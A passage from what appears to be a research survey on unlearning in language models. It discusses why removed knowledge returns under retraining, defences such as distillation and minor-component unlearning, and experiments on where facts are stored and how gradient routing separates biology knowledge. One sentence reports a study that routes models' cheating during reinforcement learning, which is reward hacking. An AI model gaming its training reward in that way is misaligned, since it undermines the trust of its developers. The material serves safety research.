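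One test for whether unlearned knowledge returns is to retrain the model on half of it and check whether the other half comes back. This test doesn't work for skills, because they can't be split into independent halves: practice on some programming tasks makes a model better at others. This limitation matters most for cybersecurity, where much of the danger comes from what a model can do rather than the facts it can recite.

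### Shared topics and shared sentences

Knowledge can return even when the new training text doesn't contain it, an effect known as benign relearning. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, had a model unlearn text from and about the Harry Potter books. After further training on passages that never mentioned Hermione Granger, the model could name her again. In this experiment and a similar one with invented authors, the missing names and titles returned more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, and less often after more extensive unlearning. The researchers also found that general, publicly available text could bring back hazardous answers in models that had unlearned the WMDP material.

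Hu and colleagues explain this by association. In a simplified example, the more strongly two words were associated in the original data, the more easily relearning one brought back the other. Results on the *BLUR* benchmark seemed to support this, since recovery was strongest with text on the same topic as the forgotten material.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, repeated the *BLUR* experiments and reached a different conclusion. The benchmark's collections of text differ in size, so some models had trained for longer than others. When every model got the same amount of training, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, even meaningless filler text brought back about as much knowledge as text about the books.

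They then tested whether similarity in topic or in sentence structure brings unlearned knowledge back, using a model that had unlearned the names of invented authors. After enough unlearning by gradient ascent, further training on other facts about the same authors restored none of the names, but training on similarly worded questions about different authors restored them quickly.

To find out why, Yoon and colleagues separated each answer into its standard phrasing and the name. Unlearning had harmed the model's ability to produce the phrasing much more than its ability to produce the name. The model had largely lost the ability to start the right kind of sentence, and once it regained that, it could produce the name too. This explanation is convincing for invented authors, because the questions and answers about them follow rigid patterns. Sentence structure may matter less for virology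 papers, which vary far more in their wording.

The finding suggests that rewording the forget questions in many ways before unlearning is a fairly easy improvement. After 50 steps of unlearning on the reworded questions, no names returned. The model also kept more of its other knowledge than with the original questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average score was 0.31 instead of 0.16 on authors it was meant to remember, and 0.49 instead of 0.40 on real authors. Both methods evidently still did a lot of damage to this other knowledge.

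### Dominant and minor components

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, studied a model's activations to find out why unlearned knowledge returns. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B as it read the forget data. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation, and many minor ones accounted for the rest. Unlearning mainly changed the dominant components. Further training reversed those changes, often by more than 90%, while changes to the minor components lasted better.

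A simplified mathematical model of training predicts this pattern. If $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along component $k$, $T$ the amount of further training and $c$ a constant, then

$$\text{share of the change reversed} \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}.$$

If $c\,\sigma_k^2\,T = 3$ for a dominant component, further training reverses 95% of the change in that component, but only 3% of the change in a component with a hundredth of the variance.

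Xiao and colleagues think that dominant components represent what many passages have in common, while minor ones represent what is specific to each passage. If so, training on any similar text would push the model back along the dominant directions. This may also explain the sentence-structure result, since a phrase that appears in every answer is something the passages have in common.

### Silent features and intact weights

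A simple example shows how a feature can disappear while the knowledge behind it stays. Suppose a model computes a feature's strength from an activation vector $x$ as

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x - b),$$

where the weights $w$ determine what the feature detects and $b$ is a threshold. If unlearning raises $b$ far enough, the feature never fires. If it does the same to every feature in a cluster, the whole cluster vanishes from the activations, and an SAE will no longer find it. Yet every $w$ is unchanged, and further training only has to lower the thresholds again.

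Real features depend on many weights in several layers, so unlearning probably doesn't work this neatly. But something similar happened in the model with the half-frozen layers. The weights that first stored the birthdays were unchanged, and changes in later layers kept the model from giving the right answers.

Examining a model's activations can't establish whether knowledge is gone. Linear probes detected little hazardous knowledge in RMU models, but Deeb and Roger note that probes aren't powerful enough to detect information in the weights, and their own test recovered information from RMU models. A map of features has the same limitation, because an empty region where the biology cluster used to be would show only that the model no longer computes those features on the text it was given.

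Removing a broad topic cluster may be especially fragile. Such a cluster presumably represents what many biology texts have in common, so it is likely to lie largely along dominant components, which further training restores fastest. SAEs could make this worse if, as Zehavi and colleagues argue, they favour large, common concepts, because they would then tend to miss the minor components where changes last. This is an inference from separate studies. CRISP, which trains virology features to stay inactive, would be a good candidate for an experiment to test it.

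### Moving further from the original weights

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, studied whether unlearned knowledge returns in small image classifiers, where they could compare the results with a model retrained from scratch without the forgotten examples. After classifiers unlearned unusual pictures of aeroplanes, their accuracy on those pictures fell to about 50%, the same as the retrained model's. After further training on the retained pictures alone, several of the unlearned models recognised nearly 100% of the forgotten ones, while the retrained model stayed at about 50%. One response to this problem is to make unlearning change the weights more.

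The models that relearned most easily had weights very close to the originals. The distance between the old and new weights predicted resistance to relearning well, so Siddiqui and colleagues designed methods that increase it. One adds random noise to all the weights and then repairs the model on retained data. Another rewards distance during training. Both resisted relearning much better than earlier methods, but the most resistant methods had the lowest accuracy on new pictures.

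The test only worked with unusual pictures, because a model can recognise an ordinary aeroplane it has never seen if it has seen many like it. Presumably a model could also work out hazardous facts that follow from ordinary biology, so no amount of change to its weights would remove them for long.

### Copying the behaviour into a new model

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that behaves as if it had never seen the forbidden material can still relearn it quickly. They trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English one until their outputs were almost identical on both English and Korean text. When both models were later trained on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A model can therefore closely imitate one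 that never learned an ability and still retain that ability in its weights.

A randomly initialized network trained to imitate the same English model learned Korean about as slowly as the English model itself. This suggested a remedy in which a developer first suppresses the unwanted ability by ordinary unlearning, then uses distillation, which trains a new model on the unlearned model's outputs. The new model learns the behaviour in those outputs but not the suppressed ability, which remains in the old model's weights.

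Training a fresh model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried a partial version, called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights $\theta$ by mixing them with random noise $N$,

$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N,$$

and then repairs the damage by distillation. The higher $\alpha$ is, the less of the old model survives and the more the repair costs ($\beta$ sets the scale of the noise and matters less). In tests on Korean and on arithmetic, the strongest settings matched the resistance of a model trained on perfectly filtered data for 60% to 80% of the computing cost. They also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

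The results on WMDP were more modest. UNDO made Gemma 2 2B more resistant to relearning in both biology and cybersecurity but lowered MMLU by an average of 4.88%, a tradeoff similar to that of other methods. Lee and colleagues attribute this to insufficient training, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the model was originally trained on. A large developer could train on far more, so the method can probably do better.

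Distillation doesn't make the initial unlearning more selective. In the arithmetic test, the model unlearned with RMU kept less addition and subtraction than a model unlearned with another method, and more of the multiplication and division it was meant to lose. It also gave worse results after distillation. If unlearning suppresses benign virology along with the hazardous kind, the distilled model will presumably lack both. Further training on hazardous text restored the neighbouring knowledge in Ataee and Triantafillou's RMU model, but after distillation that knowledge might really be gone.

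### Changing the minor components

Xiao and colleagues tried to target unlearning at the components that are hardest to restore. Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant components from the activations before calculating how far to change them. They combined it with two existing ways of disrupting activations, RMU and MLP Breaking, and with Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), a 2025 method that removes dominant components from the weight updates. The table gives the results, in percent, for Llama 3.1 8B on WMDP biology, using Deeb and Roger's test.

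| Method | Biology after unlearning | Held-out biology after retraining | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.0 | – | 65.1 |
| RMU | 26.7 | 49.8 | 45.5 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.0 | 48.7 | 46.5 |
| RMU + CIR | 27.9 | 47.6 | 63.7 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 32.2 | 39.5 | 63.5 |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9 | 58.8 | 58.7 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 29.1 | 57.5 | 60.3 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1 | 29.7 | 64.8 |
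| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8 | 26.4 | 64.5 |

With the full combination (last row), the model was still close to the guessing rate of 25% after retraining and had lost only 0.6 points on MMLU. With MLP Breaking alone, it regained almost 87% of its original margin above chance and lost more than 6 points on MMLU. In cybersecurity, the full combination scored 31.6% after retraining, compared with 55.8% for MLP Breaking alone.

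Most of the improvement comes from CIR. Adding MCU by itself barely helped, and adding it to MLP Breaking and CIR lowered the biology score by only 3.3 points, which could be due to chance because the test has at most 157 held-out questions. But CIR also works by avoiding dominant components, so its success supports the same explanation, as does a control experiment. When the researchers removed middling or random components instead of dominant ones, the biology scores after retraining were 29.3% and 29.7% respectively, practically the same as with CIR alone.

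Avoiding the dominant components also seems to protect the rest of the model, which makes sense if those components encode what many texts have in common. However, Xiao and colleagues measured utility with MMLU and general text, and they report no separate scores for virology or computer security, where good overall scores can hide large losses. The method may well be more selective than RMU, but we can't tell from these figures.

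### Making relearning slower

Some defences try to make the unlearned state more stable without showing that they remove the knowledge from the weights. In *SAUL*, Choi, Yang and Park (2026) look for weights at which forgetting survives small random or adverse changes, and stop training the model to forget once it has forgotten enough. They report a good balance between forgetting and utility on WMDP, but caution that stability under small changes does not by itself imply resistance to recovery.

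Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, try to make retraining itself harder. A model learns by following the slope of its loss, so they look for weights around which the loss on harmful data is nearly flat, so that each step of harmful training achieves little. They found that this made unlearned models more resistant to relearning and largely preserved their general abilities.

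Slower relearning is useful if it makes misuse too expensive, but it is poor evidence that the knowledge was removed. Deeb and Roger argue that the number of training steps needed for recovery doesn't show whether knowledge is hidden or missing, especially when a defence deliberately slows training. When they applied their test to a model protected by RepNoise, an earlier defence of this kind, the model's accuracy on the held-out facts rose as high as the unprotected model's.

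## Models in which the storage location is known

Unlearning may often leave knowledge in the weights, so several methods try to find the weights that store it and change only those. This is meant to remove the knowledge more thoroughly and do less damage elsewhere, but researchers disagree about whether it helps. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a given fact, so some researchers have trained facts into weights they chose in advance.

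### Tracing a fact and editing it

The doubts go back to research on model editing, which changes single facts in a trained model. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) took 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, could complete correctly. They compared how strongly each layer seemed to hold a fact with how well editing that layer could replace the fact with a falsehood.

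They located the facts with causal tracing. Given the words "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Random noise added to the vectors for the landmark's name lowers this to 0.001. The researchers then copy the original activations from a few neighbouring layers back into the noisy run and measure the tracing effect:

$$p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise, restored layers}) - p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise}).$$

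A large effect means that those layers carry the information.

The edits used ROME, a method that rewrites part of a single layer. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, edits worked slightly worse on facts with a larger tracing effect (correlation −0.13). Across nine layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

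ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods and other tasks. In the task closest to unlearning, they erased a fact by making the correct answer less likely. Across all tasks and methods, the layer alone explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

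They think an edit to one layer can override information from other layers: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Tracing shows where information travels while the model reads a text, which may not be the best place to intervene. An edit that only overrides a fact would presumably leave it in the weights, but they did not retrain the edited models to see whether the original facts came back.

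### Selected weights against random ones

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, asked the same question about unlearning. They studied MLPs, the blocks in each layer that seem to hold much of a model's factual knowledge. An MLP's output is a weighted sum of stored vectors,

$$\text{output} = \sum_i m_i v_i,$$

where each value vector $v_i$ is part of the weights and each $m_i$ depends on the text. Attribution methods score the value vectors by how much they seem to contribute to the target knowledge.

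The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B unlearn some of the invented authors in TOFU. They used each of three attribution methods (Activations, MemFlex and WAGLE) to select 10% of the value vectors, and changed only those. As a control, they changed a random 10%. They then blended the original and unlearned weights in different proportions, plotted forgetting against retention for each blend, and measured the area under the curve. On Llama, random selection scored 0.529, while the three methods scored between 0.491 and 0.525. On OLMo, random selection scored 0.582, while the best of the three methods scored 0.542.

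Either the methods picked the wrong weights, or picking the right ones doesn't matter. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing where the knowledge is stored. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA* that using a second attribution method to find out would be circular, because it would only measure whether the two methods agree, and both could be wrong.

Lee and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing the storage location themselves. They first trained all of a model's weights on the authors it should remember. They then taught it the remaining authors by training only a random 10% of the value vectors. Finally, they made it unlearn those authors by changing either the same vectors or a different random 10%.

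The true location had no clear advantage. With NPO on Llama, for instance, the true location scored 0.619 and the wrong one 0.625. The researchers made 16 such comparisons, covering four unlearning methods, two models and two measures, and every p-value was above 0.3. They also took a more direct approach, training the MLPs to reproduce the outputs of a model that had never seen the forgotten authors, but this worked about as well in the wrong location.

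One reason may be that the chosen vectors held facts about the authors the model should remember, and other things it had learned before, as well as facts about the authors it should forget. Changing them was therefore probably no safer than changing any other tenth of the vectors. The researchers also judged forgetting by the models' outputs and did no relearning test, so the experiment would not have shown whether changing the right vectors removed the knowledge while changing the wrong ones only suppressed it.

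### How LACUNA fixes the location

LACUNA gives the forgotten and retained facts separate weights. Boglioni and colleagues started with 1,200 profiles of invented people and divided them into six groups. Each group got its own 5% of the weights, scattered at random through the network, with no overlap. (They left out the input embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two blocks.)

They then continued training two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on a mixture of ordinary text and text about these people. Ordinary text could change any weight, but text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, a restriction known as gradient masking. The training hardly affected the models' general test scores.

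The models had to forget details from three of the groups and keep details from the other three. Both sets cover email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licence numbers. The right place to intervene is a known 15% of the weights.

With only 1% or 2% of the weights per group, neither model memorised the details well enough to be useful. Five percent of the weights is a lot for facts about roughly 200 people, but this probably has more to do with the difficulty of training a model this way than with the space the facts need.

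Scattered weights are also an unnatural place to store facts, since storage in an ordinary model presumably follows the network's structure to some extent. A method that selects whole layers or modules can't select a random 15% of individual weights, although it could still change those weights more than the ones around them.

### Localization precision

Boglioni and colleagues measure how well an unlearning method finds the right weights. They give each weight a score $s$ for how much the method changed it, or for how far the change reversed what the weight had learned about the profiles. Localization precision is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the right set scores higher than one from outside it:

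$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{in}} > s_{\text{out}}),$$

with ties counting as half. Suppose two weights in the right set score 5 and 2, and two outside it score 3 and 1. The inside weight wins three of the four possible comparisons, so the AUC is 0.75. A method that changes weights without regard to the right set gets 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The researchers tried several ways of scoring the weights and reported the highest AUC for each method, which favours the methods under test.

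The experiment compared three existing methods with OracleGrad, which is given the true storage location and can change only the weights that hold the groups to be forgotten. Its training objective is plain gradient difference. The table gives the results for email addresses in the 1B model. The forget and retain columns show the percentage of correct-answer tokens that the model still predicted.

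| Method | Localization precision (AUC) | Forget data (%) | Retained data (%) | Change in MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2 | 58.8 | +0.1 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8 | 98.0 | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7 | 100.0 | −1.8 |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.2 |

None of the existing methods concentrated its changes on the weights that stored the knowledge. OracleGrad's high AUC is expected because it could change only these weights. More notably, its very simple objective produced better forgetting than more sophisticated ones when limited to these weights. In the 7B model, SimNPO lowered MMLU scores by 25 to 31 points, depending on the field, while OracleGrad lowered them by at most 1.5.

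Boglioni and colleagues also tested whether forgotten details would resurface. They trained the unlearned models to answer questions about a separate set of people, then prompted the models up to 200 times about each of 100 forgotten profiles. OracleGrad leaked email addresses for the fewest profiles, SimNPO for somewhat more, and MemFlex and AlphaEdit for many.

### Exceptions among the fields

Knowing the location did not consistently help. For phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO did as well as OracleGrad on the resurfacing test, although its AUC was never above 0.516. With MemFlex, the 7B model leaked no phone numbers. SimNPO and OracleGrad leaked largely the same profiles, so some details may simply be hard to remove.

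OracleGrad was also not always the best at forgetting. The 7B model still predicted 11.0% of the tokens in forgotten phone numbers after OracleGrad, compared with 1.1% after SimNPO, but SimNPO also caused a large drop in the model's MMLU score.

For email addresses in the 7B model, MemFlex matched OracleGrad's forget, retain and MMLU scores, with an AUC of 0.500. But single-token accuracy did not reveal the damage MemFlex had done to the retained data. MemFlex gave the complete correct answers in that data almost no probability, while OracleGrad gave them 99.9%.

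A more important problem than these exceptions is that OracleGrad differs from SimNPO in three ways at once. It has a different objective, it may change only a few weights, and it is told which ones. Lee and colleagues also ran their objective on a wrong set of weights of the same size, but Boglioni and colleagues did not, so OracleGrad's advantage may come partly from changing fewer weights.

The test of retention is also fairly easy, because the details to keep were always of a different type from those to forget. It was designed this way because some methods did badly when both were of the same type. Telling email addresses from phone numbers is much easier than telling hazardous virology from medical virology.

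### Studies in which location helped

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that causal tracing finds the wrong part of the process. When a model recalls which sport an athlete plays, earlier layers look up the sport and add it to the athlete's representation, and later components extract it and turn it into an answer. Methods that trace effects on the output tend to pick these later components. Changing them can block one route to the answer but leave the fact available through other routes.

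To find the lookup layers, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the activations, and chose the layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose fastest. They then edited the sports of 16 or 64 athletes in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They compared edits to the lookup layers, to the components found by tracing and to random components, changing the same number of weights each time.

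Edits to the lookup layers carried over much better to multiple-choice questions, where the models gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than with the other choices of what to edit. Guo and colleagues also used Deeb and Roger's test, retraining the models on half the edited athletes and asking about the rest. The models recovered about 20% of the original facts after edits to the lookup layers, compared with as much as 63% after edits guided by causal tracing.

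That relearning result comes from a single task. In the other tasks, the facts came back too easily or not at all, regardless of which weights the researchers had changed. The advantage also shrank when they edited facts about every athlete in one sport instead of a random selection, which is closer to removing a whole subject. Most choices of weights then did about equally well, though editing the lookup layers did slightly better on multiple-choice questions.

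Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Identity Lives*, studied image-and-text models that had learned facts about invented people and had to forget some of them. Causal tracing pointed to MLPs in the early and middle layers. As a second test, the researchers copied weights from the trained model into one that had never learned about these people. The MLP weights alone restored about 80% of what the MLP and attention weights restored together.

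A third test used sensitivities like those in Ataee and Triantafillou's study to measure how much questions about identity depended on the same weights as questions about clothing or hair. The overlap was lowest in the MLPs, which the other two tests had also pointed to.

Ko and colleagues then applied NPO to equal-sized sets of MLP layers in Qwen2.5-VL and to a set of attention layers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

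| Layers changed | People to forget | People to remember |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0 | 83.4 |
| MLPs with the largest tracing effect | 50.0 | 76.8 |
| MLPs with a middling effect | 66.0 | 72.3 |
| MLPs with the smallest effect | 16.0 | 17.2 |
| Random MLPs | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Attention layers with a strong effect | 74.0 | 76.5 |

Only the MLPs with the largest effect combined substantial forgetting with good retention. Choosing layers at random ruined the model, a much worse result than in Lee and colleagues' experiments. But each row is a single run at one setting, so gentler training of the random layers might have done less damage. Lee and colleagues compared whole curves partly to avoid relying on a single setting.

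The full method, which also trains the model to keep describing the forgotten people's pictures correctly, resisted retraining well. After further training on some of the forgotten people, accuracy on the others rose by an average of 2.3 points, compared with 8.7 points for NPO applied to the whole network. Ko and colleagues caution that their benchmark may make storage look more local than it is in deployed models, which learn from web text that repeats the same facts in many forms.

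Some knowledge from ordinary training also seems to have an identifiable location. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, found MLP vectors that encode particular concepts in two open models. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors, but ablating them removed the associated knowledge.

### When the right place is not the best place

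In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) give the clearest example of accurate localization that doesn't help with unlearning. They taught Qwen2.5-7B invented facts by training either the model's own weights or LoRA, a small set of added weights. A scoring method distinguished the two locations with an AUC of 0.981. But the place where a fact was stored was the better place to unlearn it for only 17 of 36 facts, about what chance would predict.

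This is because LoRA was the better place to intervene for 35 of the 36, almost regardless of where the fact was stored. Similarly, in GPT-J the layer mattered a great deal, but the location of the individual fact hardly mattered.

Qian and colleagues propose choosing weights by the predicted effect of the actual unlearning step. Let $F$ be the forgetting that a small change to a group of weights should produce, $R$ and $P$ the expected damage to retained and specially protected behaviour, and $N$ the effect on neutral text. The group's score is

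$$\frac{F - \max(R,\,P,\,0)}{|N| + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The best groups depend on the training objective. For NPO and SimNPO, the two selections shared only about 14% of all the groups that either one included.

On a version of TOFU, this approach did only slightly better than random selection. Activations, MemFlex and WAGLE did worse than random, as Lee and colleagues had also found. On LACUNA's 7B model, the new approach, with an optional revision of the selection partway through, beat three selected rival methods under NPO and three under SimNPO. With gradient difference, the ranking varied by field, and all eight rival methods beat the new approach on birth cities. No single rule for choosing where to intervene worked best in every test, even with the facts in known weights.

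### Reconciling the results

The studies differ in what they controlled for and in how they tested forgetting.

| Study | Was the location known in advance? | Comparison with another location? | Relearning or resurfacing test? | Did location help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No |
| Lee and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Qian and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
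| Boglioni and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Mostly |
| Guo and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ko and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes, for the full method | Yes |

The three studies that found no benefit judged the models only by their immediate outputs, while the three that found a benefit also tried to restore the knowledge. This suggests that location matters little for suppressing knowledge but more for removing it, because a change almost anywhere downstream of a stored fact can block the answer without altering the fact. Deeb and Roger's model with half-frozen layers fits this explanation, since it quickly recovered the birthdays it had unlearned.

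The test used can't explain all the results, since Ko and colleagues saw a large benefit before any retraining. Whether other knowledge shares the location probably matters too. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) treats where knowledge is stored and how much structure it shares with other knowledge as separate influences on unlearning. LACUNA keeps the forgotten and retained profiles in different weights, and Ko and colleagues chose the modules with the least overlap, whereas the right location in Lee and colleagues' models also held a lot of other knowledge.

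An experiment on LACUNA's models could test both explanations, but none of these studies ran it. Researchers would apply the same unlearning objective to the weights that store the details in one model and to a random set of the same size in another. They would match the two models for forgetting and retention, then retrain both on some of the forgotten details. If the details left out of retraining came back only in the model with the random weights changed, location would matter for removal.

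### From isolated facts to whole subjects

Even a clear result from these studies would not apply directly to feature clusters, which concern activations rather than weights. The studies also deal mostly with isolated facts, such as an athlete's sport or a person's phone number, while the clusters of interest here cover whole subjects.

Many weights in several layers help to produce or read a single direction, so a map of features isn't enough to determine which weights to change. Causal tracing, which also works on activations, failed to predict the best layer to edit in GPT-J. A virology cluster could be an equally poor guide to which weights to change. CRISP avoids this problem by using features to define what training should suppress and letting training determine which weights change.

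Whole subjects are probably harder to locate than isolated facts. A model can lose one invented person's phone number without losing another's, but facts about how viruses spread, mutate and cause disease depend on one another. Ataee and Triantafillou found that many of the weights most sensitive to hazardous biology were also among the most sensitive to benign biology. For cybersecurity, the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) warns that updating just a small part of a model may remove only some of the target's influence, because knowledge seems to be spread over many layers and contexts.

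Boglioni and colleagues caution that ordinary models may not store memories very locally, in which case better localization methods would find little. They suggest that developers who train on sensitive data may do better to confine what the model memorises to chosen weights or modules during training.

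## Models trained with different degrees of separation between biology and other knowledge

If training can confine knowledge to chosen weights, researchers can also use it to test whether separation reduces the damage unlearning does to other knowledge. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt trained six language models on the same text, separating biology from other subjects to different degrees, and then made all six unlearn biology in the same ways. The models with better separation lost less of their other knowledge, although how much less depended on the unlearning method.

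Earlier studies of entanglement mostly compared different pieces of knowledge in one model. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, had image classifiers unlearn sets of 3,000 pictures whose representations had low, medium or high overlap with those of the remaining pictures. Every method did worse at high overlap than at low. But the sets contained different pictures, so other differences between them might have made some sets harder to unlearn. The comparison of well-connected and isolated facts by Shah and colleagues has the same weakness. To avoid it, researchers have to test the same knowledge in different models, which requires some control over entanglement during training.

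### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, every text can change every weight. The model predicts the next token, and an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error in that prediction. These numbers form the gradient, which is used to adjust each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed multiplying parts of the gradient by a mask that depends on the text. In its simplest form, a weight $\theta_i$ changes after a text $x$ according to

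$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\, m_i(x)\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_i},$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\eta$ is the step size and $m_i(x)$ is the mask. With a mask of 1 the weight learns normally, and with a mask of 0 it learns nothing from that text.

The original method masks activations, which interrupts the backward calculation and so distorts the gradients of other weights. It also lets some of the routed text change protected weights. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems with a variant called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which calculates the whole gradient as usual and then discards the parts that belong to protected weights.

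For the biology experiment, each of a model's 16 layers has a small reserved section. It consists of one of the layer's 32 attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in its MLP. SGTM then treats the training text in three ways:

| Text | Biology weights while the model reads | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Biology articles | on | biology weights only |
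| A random 10% of other articles | off (set to zero) | other weights only |
| The remaining 90% of other articles | on | all weights |

Biology articles still pass through the whole network, so the biology weights can build on the grammar and general knowledge stored elsewhere. The model processes some articles with the biology weights off, which trains the rest of the network to work without them.

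SGTM is designed to let developers delete the biology weights after training. Wybitul and colleagues kept these weights because they wanted only to separate biology from other knowledge.

### Absorption

The articles that can change all the weights include many on medicine and the environment, which contain plenty of biology. Cloud and colleagues found that most of this biology apparently doesn't spread through the whole network, an effect they call absorption.

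Suppose the biology weights have already learned about cell membranes from labelled biology articles. When an unlabelled medical article mentions a membrane, those weights are on and help predict the next words, so the error is small and the other weights have little left to learn. The medical article may also train the biology weights further, which would strengthen the effect.

In one test, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million parameters, routing only the token "California" to a single dimension of its activation space. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that dimension included "California" as well as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed.

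Shilov and colleagues measured absorption in small models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with some weights reserved for Spanish. Unlabelled Spanish text changed the Spanish weights, relative to their size, much more than English text did. In one model, they estimated that the other weights learned only as much Spanish from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000, a leakage of about 0.7%. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

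Two languages are easier to tell apart than biology and medicine, so leakage in biology could be much higher. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) did find a similar effect in larger models, though. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, they applied routing in later training to models of up to 8 billion parameters, and routing only the detected forms of cheating also kept undetected forms from taking hold.

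### Six models and one body of text

All six models have 254 million parameters and were trained on about 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Wikipedia's topic classifier labeled the articles by topic. Biology articles made up about 3.7% of the tokens and were the forget data. Articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment were the adjacent data, and all other articles were the retain data.

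The models differ in the share of training steps that used SGTM: 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. Ordinary training always came first, so the 40% model trained normally for about 5,800 of its 9,689 steps before SGTM began. Wybitul and colleagues avoided scattering the SGTM steps at random through training because absorption would then have separated biology strongly even in the models with few such steps.

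### Measuring the separation

To check that the training had worked, they recorded each model's last-layer activations on 1,024 test passages for each pair of domains. They averaged the activations over each passage and scaled the resulting vector to length 1. This represents each passage as a point and each domain as a cloud of points.

Their main measure comes from Zhao and colleagues. It divides the spread within the two clouds by the distance between them. Let $F$ be the forget passages and $R$ the retained ones, with $\phi_i$ the point for passage $i$. Let $\mu_F$ and $\mu_R$ be the centres of the two clouds and $\mu$ the centre of all the points together. The entanglement score is

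$$\frac{\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{i \in F}\lVert \phi_i-\mu_F\rVert^2+\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R}\lVert \phi_i-\mu_R\rVert^2}{\frac12\left(\lVert \mu_F-\mu\rVert^2+\lVert \mu_R-\mu\rVert^2\right)}.$$

Points on a line show how the score works, if we ignore the scaling. If the biology points are at 0 and 2 and the others are at 4 and 6, each cloud has a spread of 1 and each centre is 2 from the overall centre, so the score is $2/4 = 0.5$. If the other points move to 1 and 3, the clouds overlap, each centre is 0.5 from the overall centre, and the score rises to $2/0.25 = 8$.

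The other two measures compare the whole clouds. Maximum mean discrepancy can detect differences in shape as well as in the position of the centre. The sliced Wasserstein distance estimates how far the points of one cloud would have to move to match the other.

Biology became more separate from the other domains on all three measures as the share of SGTM steps grew. The largest increase in separation came between 40% and 60%, so the suite is closer to two groups of three models than to six evenly spaced ones.

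Biology separated from the adjacent fields only about two-thirds as much as from the retained subjects. The adjacent fields and retained subjects also separated slightly from each other, even though SGTM treated them identically. Wybitul and colleagues suspect that absorption is the cause, since medical articles contain unlabelled biology. If so, the training separates biology less from the adjacent fields because they share content with it.

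### Less damage for the same forgetting

The researchers then applied three unlearning methods to every model, without giving the methods any information about the reserved weights.

Weighted Gradient Ascent (WGA) makes the model worse at biology while continuing to train it on retained text. It multiplies each biology token's loss by $p^{0.1}$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to that token, so tokens the model already predicts poorly get less weight. A token with a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.99, while one with a probability of 0.001 gets 0.5.

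Weight Divergence Regularization (WDR), the method from Siddiqui and colleagues, trains the model only on retained text and rewards distance from the original weights. The third method is RMU.

The six models started with different losses, so the researchers measured how far each model's loss rose from its own starting point. They ran each method with four to six settings and five random seeds, and compared the models when the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which raises perplexity by roughly half. The table compares the model with no SGTM training to the models with at least 60%.

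| Method | Extra damage to retained knowledge without SGTM | Adjacent fields |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | about 4 times as much | about 4 times as much |
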